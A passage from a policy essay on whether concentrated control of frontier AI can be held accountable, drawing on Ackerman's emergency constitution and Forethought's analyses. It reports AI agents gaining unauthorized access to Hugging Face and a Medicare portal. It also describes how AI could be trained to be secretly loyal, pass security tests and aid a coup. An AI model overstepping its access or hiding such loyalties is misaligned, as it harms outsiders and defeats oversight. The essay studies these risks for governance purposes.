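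This is a good reason not to choose a policy by putting numbers into the formula. It is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their claim that nonproliferation makes AI risks worse in the long run is itself a judgement about probabilities. The controllers can't avoid the formula by saying that the risks are unknown, because their case for the restriction already assumes that it makes catastrophe less likely. They would still have to say roughly by how much, and why people elsewhere should rely on their estimate. A plan would be easier to accept if it gave those people some real say over the controllers, because they would then have less to lose, even if nobody ever agreed on the chance of extinction.

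## Whether those who control AI can be kept to the purpose of safety

Giving people elsewhere a say over those who control AI helps only if the controllers have to listen. In the past, rulers usually had to listen to somebody, because they couldn't govern alone. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and the elected German government fled. The new chancellor, Wolfgang Kapp, lasted less than a week because workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money.

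Kapp failed because he needed thousands of people to work for him and they refused. When officials use a power for other purposes, as Waldron warned they would, such refusal has been one of the last defences. If AI could do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state or a general could openly replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. People inside an AI project could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them. Military robots trained this way, for example, could pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Finally, a few officials or executives could keep exclusive access to systems that are far better than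 any human at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use them to gain influence until nobody could resist.

Each method reduces the number of people who have to take part. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, each with an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 2 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the figures are only illustrative, but a smaller plot is easier to hide.

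Soldiers' refusal to obey orders was never a fully reliable safeguard. In June 1989 Chinese soldiers fired on crowds in Beijing, although at least one general had refused to lead his troops into the city. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and it might refuse more consistently than a frightened conscript. But soldiers decide separately, whereas a thousand copies of one model will probably all refuse or all obey. The safeguard then depends on whoever trains the model, and on whether anyone else can find out what they trained it to do.

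AI could also make an abusive government harder to remove. In the invented case, the even policy cut everyone's yearly risk by 8.5 in 100,000, and a 1 percent chance of abuse added only 5 in 100,000, but that calculation assumed the abuse would end. If a government that starts abusing its power never stops, the chance of living under abuse rises to about 2 percent in the second year, which adds 10 in 100,000 to the risk and outweighs the benefit. By the tenth year, the chance is almost 10 percent and the added risk is 48 in 100,000.

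All this depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists several possible outcomes of building AGI. In one, little changes because progress runs into bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. In another, AI improves itself so fast that the first project to build AGI gradually becomes a de facto world government. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, so rules against plotting one wouldn't prevent it.

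Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose adapting constitutional checks to AI by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and applying the separation of powers and federalism to all four. They argue that these systems now shape society much as institutions do, but don't claim that the systems are persons. Their proposal may help with systems that act in ways nobody intended, but it is less useful against a coup, where the danger is that AI would do exactly what a president or chief executive wanted.

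### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. It concludes that merging them would probably reduce racing between western companies and concentrate power, and that the effects on the race with China and on the theft of model weights are unclear. Its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it describes this as very uncertain.

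A rival company has the expertise to notice problems with a competitor's system and a motive to publicise them. Rivals also give customers somewhere else to go, so each company has a reason to sell its best models instead of keeping them for itself. A single project would face neither pressure. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can work much more closely with one project than with five.

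A government could try to replace these pressures with rules. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Forethought thinks such rules would be weaker than competition, because a company that ignores its competitors may go out of business, whereas a government can change its policy.

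A balance among several companies may not last long either. Once AI does most AI research, a small lead could grow until one company dominates the rest. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The rules could also require it to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. But enforcing these rules against the most powerful company in the world would pose much the same difficulty as supervising a single project.

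Supporters of concentration can reply that a few accountable holders are easier to supervise than many. Qualified inspectors are scarce and could watch one project much more closely than five, and the public would know whom to blame if something went wrong.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any AI project that insiders try to give the AI a secret loyalty. If there were only one project, inspectors would catch an attempt 60 percent of the time. If five companies each ran a project, inspectors would have to divide their attention and would catch an attempt only 30 percent of the time, but each of the four rival companies would also have a separate 30 percent chance of catching it.

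| | One project | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given attempt goes unnoticed | 40% | 17% |
| Chance of at least one unnoticed attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |

So the reply is partly right. Any given attempt is more likely to go unnoticed in the single project, but five companies have more insiders who might try, so at least one unnoticed attempt is about twice as likely with five companies. But those plotters would control only one company's systems, and the other four companies could help resist them. In this example, the five companies are safer if a hidden loyalty in one of them is less than about half as likely to lead to a seizure of power as a hidden loyalty in the single project. That seems plausible while the companies are roughly equal, but much less plausible if one is far ahead.

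Supervisors also need a penalty they are willing to use. A government can suspend one of five companies and rely on the other four. If it suspends its only project, all its frontier work stops, and officials who fear China will hesitate to do that. And if the government runs the project, the inspectors and the people they inspect may both answer to the president. The reply is therefore more convincing for two or three companies under an independent regulator than for a state-run project.

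### The companies' record in 2026

A few companies already had the strongest systems in 2026, and their record is mixed. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an AI company's agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

The two intrusions show that restricting AI to a few careful companies doesn't by itself keep it under control. These companies had money, skilled staff and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, but their agents still gained access that nobody had authorized. The intrusions also put at risk outsiders who had no say in how the companies ran their agents. They don't show that wider access would be safer, since fifty companies with similar systems would probably have had more incidents.

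These incidents are much weaker evidence about abuse of power, because as far as anyone outside the companies knows, no executive ordered the agents to break into anything. The agents went beyond what their developers wanted, whereas people plotting a coup would need AI that did exactly as they asked. The remedies for these two dangers can conflict. A developer that made its AI follow every order would reduce the danger of another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but its leaders could then use that AI to seize power. A safe system would have to accept correction from its developers and still refuse to help them in a coup, and outsiders would need a way to test for both.

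Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence of whether controllers keep to their stated purpose. It was lawful and public, so it was not an abuse of power in the sense that worried Shklar. But the company had made the promise to itself and could drop it. Supporters of a single project could blame competition, since Anthropic didn't want to stop while its rivals went on. Merging the American companies would remove part of that reason, but the merged project could still rewrite its own rules unless somebody else had authority over them.

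### Who can enforce the safeguards

The available safeguards differ most in what happens if a company refuses to cooperate. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed work inside a company with its permission. The White House Accord of September 2026, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

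Illinois's SB 315 makes audits a legal requirement, so a company can't cancel them when they become inconvenient. But Congress can override state laws on AI, and the companies have a strong incentive to ask it to.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. These powers depend on companies wanting European customers, and they may not reach a model that a company uses only for its own research. The law also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

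| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | Would it bind an American government project? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Nobody, unless a contract allows it | Only if the project invited them |
| White House Accord | Nobody, in law | No |
| Audits under SB 315 | The state of Illinois | Almost certainly not |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The European Commission | Not if it served only national security |

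The last column should worry supporters of a government-led project, because all four safeguards are for companies. An American state generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, and the EU could hardly inspect a secret American laboratory. If the federal government took over frontier AI to make it safer, the project would therefore escape nearly all existing outside checks, and Congress would have to create new ones.

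### Could AI powers expire like emergency powers?

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes checks on a government that has just received extraordinary powers. He thinks a terrorist attack like September 11 does not threaten the existence of a stable democracy but does cause panic. He wants the government to be able to reassure people by acting quickly to prevent a second attack, but he worries that politicians will use the panic to restrict liberty permanently.

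His main device is a rising threshold for renewal:

| Period | Share of the legislature that must agree |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | A majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

After about seven months, a little over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. The president would know this from the start, so he would have a reason to use his powers carefully. Legislators who dislike the emergency could vote for it at first, when it would pass anyway, and oppose it later without looking soft on terrorism.

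A president who needs the opposition's votes will also be tempted to hide his mistakes from it. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would decide how much to make public and would report to the legislature before each vote. After the emergency, an inquest with an opposition majority would have a year to publish its findings.

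South Africa has a simpler version, in which extending an emergency beyond the first few months requires the votes of 60 percent of the National Assembly. When Ackerman wrote, one party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's support. For this reason, he wants the threshold to keep rising.

This design is hard to transfer to AI, first because of its trigger. Ackerman insists that an actual attack must occur before a government can declare an emergency. Security services always describe threats as serious, and their reports are secret, so a government that could declare an emergency over a feared attack could do so at almost any time. But the case for concentrated AI control rests on preventing a disaster that has not happened and that might leave nobody to respond afterwards. Ackerman even allows that sweeping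 powers may be a plausible response to a threat to a state's existence, which is the kind of threat that supporters of concentrated control describe.

A smaller public incident could serve as a partial substitute. If AI agents shut down a hospital's computers, everyone could see that it had happened, and a government could reasonably limit the training of similar systems for two months. The government would need much more evidence to justify giving one project sole control of frontier AI.

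It is harder to decide what should happen when the power expires. Prisoners held without trial go home when the detention power expires, but an AI project's models still exist after its authority expires, and its staff still know how to use them. If its rivals could then go back to racing, a fifth of the legislature could also end a restriction that was keeping people safe. It would be better to treat the restriction separately from the project's authority. A limit that binds everyone, including the government, could stay until a majority repealed it, because it gives nobody exclusive use of a dangerous system. The project's permission to train and use models that others may not have would need the rising majorities. If a vote failed, the project would have to stop and hand its models to a custodian who could keep them secure but not use them.

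Two months may also be far too long. If AI made research ten times faster, as in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a project could do twenty months' work between votes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a project's technical teams report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability from a set list. The same events could trigger votes in the legislature. If every fourfold increase required a vote, a project that increased its effective compute 64-fold in a year would face three votes beyond the regular ones.

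The legislators would need independent technical advice as well as documents. If they relied on the project's own AI to explain its work, a secret loyalty in that AI could distort the advice they used to decide how to vote. Ackerman also accepted that his scheme protects a group only as far as that group has influence in the legislature. He thought it would do more for Arab and Muslim minorities in Europe than for the smaller ones in America. People abroad have no votes in Congress, so even an 80 percent threshold might not protect them.

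Tribe and Gudridge (2004) oppose a special regime. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, a reply to Ackerman, they complain that talk of leaving the Constitution behind has become common. Terrorism is at least covered by a developed body of criminal law, which a government can keep or return to. The United States has very little law for frontier AI, so Congress would have to write the ordinary rules before anyone could treat a government monopoly as a temporary exception to them.

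Under one further rule, drawn from Rome's emergency dictatorships, the people who certify that the danger requires a single AI project could not then run it. The consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself, so he had no personal reason to exaggerate the crisis. Ackerman considers the Roman dictatorship but rejects it as a model for modern states.

### A test for proposals

The arguments so far suggest six things to ask of any plan that would give a few people control of frontier AI for the sake of safety:

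| Requirement | What the plan's supporters have to show |
|---|---|
| Need | The plan would reduce a particular danger, and by roughly how much, on evidence that outsiders can examine |
| Milder alternatives | No plan that gives anyone less power would work nearly as well |
| Shared burden | The controllers accept the limits they set for others, or can justify the exception to those who bear the burden |
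| Compensation | People who lose something get money, access or influence in return |
| Expiry | The power ends unless people outside the project renew it, and it is practically possible to end it |
| Outside review | People whom the controllers neither choose nor pay can see what the project does and can stop it |

A plan that meets no real need fails, whatever its other merits. Expiry dates and outside review matter more for AI than for most policies, because they let people correct mistaken judgments about the other criteria. Compensation matters least, since money can't restore a lost say in government.

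### One government-led project

Supporters of putting all American AGI development into one government project can show some need for it, since it would end the race between American companies and could have better security. But they have to show that merging the projects makes people safer, not just that AI is dangerous. China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model. Forethought adds that a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down, even with a larger lead.

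The single project does worst on the question of whether milder alternatives are available. On the earlier figures, making two hasty companies careful appears to bring nearly all the benefit of merging them. The government could also secure several companies' computers and, as Forethought suggests, require a central body to approve each much more capable model. The case for a single project would be much stronger if the government had tried such rules and companies had evaded them, or if it could protect only one site from foreign spies. Forethought admits that good regulation is hard and that it may be wrong about both points.

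The project would not share the burden, because it would build what it forbade everyone else to build. Giving the project less to do would reduce this difference. Forethought describes a version in which the project would only carry out the first, most expensive stage of training and test the results for safety. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would protect American customers better than people abroad. A project run jointly by several governments, the subject of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), could give foreigners a say, but only if their governments joined.

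Compensation would probably go to the wrong people. The American Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, so companies whose chips it seized could claim large sums. But a researcher who could no longer study frontier models, or a clinic in Kenya that had hoped to use them, would get nothing. Guaranteed access at a low price would help both more than payments to shareholders would.

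The project could meet the expiry requirement if its permission to train and use stronger models lapsed unless legislators renewed it by a larger majority each time, and if a custodian outside the project was ready to take the models. The custodian would have to exist before the first vote. Otherwise, after several years, the project might be the only organisation able to keep the models secure, and legislators would have little choice but to renew its permission.

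Outside review needs the most work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an internal audit, a team that estimates risks separately from the people who manage them, and a representative through whom staff could dissent anonymously. She would also extend legal whistleblower protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. For emergencies, she points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

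These are good ways to tell leaders that a model is escaping control, but they help less if the leaders are the problem. Her dangerous-capability reports would go to the project's board, to named officials in the executive branch, and to the project's audit and risk teams. She also wants a plan for dealing with power grabs inside the project, and Congress would give her board legal authority. To pass the test, though, some of these reports would also have to go directly to people the president can't dismiss, such as an opposition-led committee in Congress with its own engineers.

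A Manhattan Project for AI that met all these conditions would look very different from the original, which was secret, under military command, and largely hidden even from Congress. Supporters might object that so many conditions would slow the project until China overtook it. They could be right, and that would be a reason to weigh the danger of losing the race against the danger of unchecked control. But the objection would also weaken their original argument that the project would make AI safer.

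The present arrangement does badly on the same test. Nobody has shown that the public needs several companies to race towards AGI, people outside the companies share the danger without having agreed to it, and the companies' power has no time limit. So a government project that fails the test may still be better than keeping the present arrangement. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A carefully limited single project could well be safer than an unregulated race, but its supporters should also have to compare it with several companies under enforced rules.
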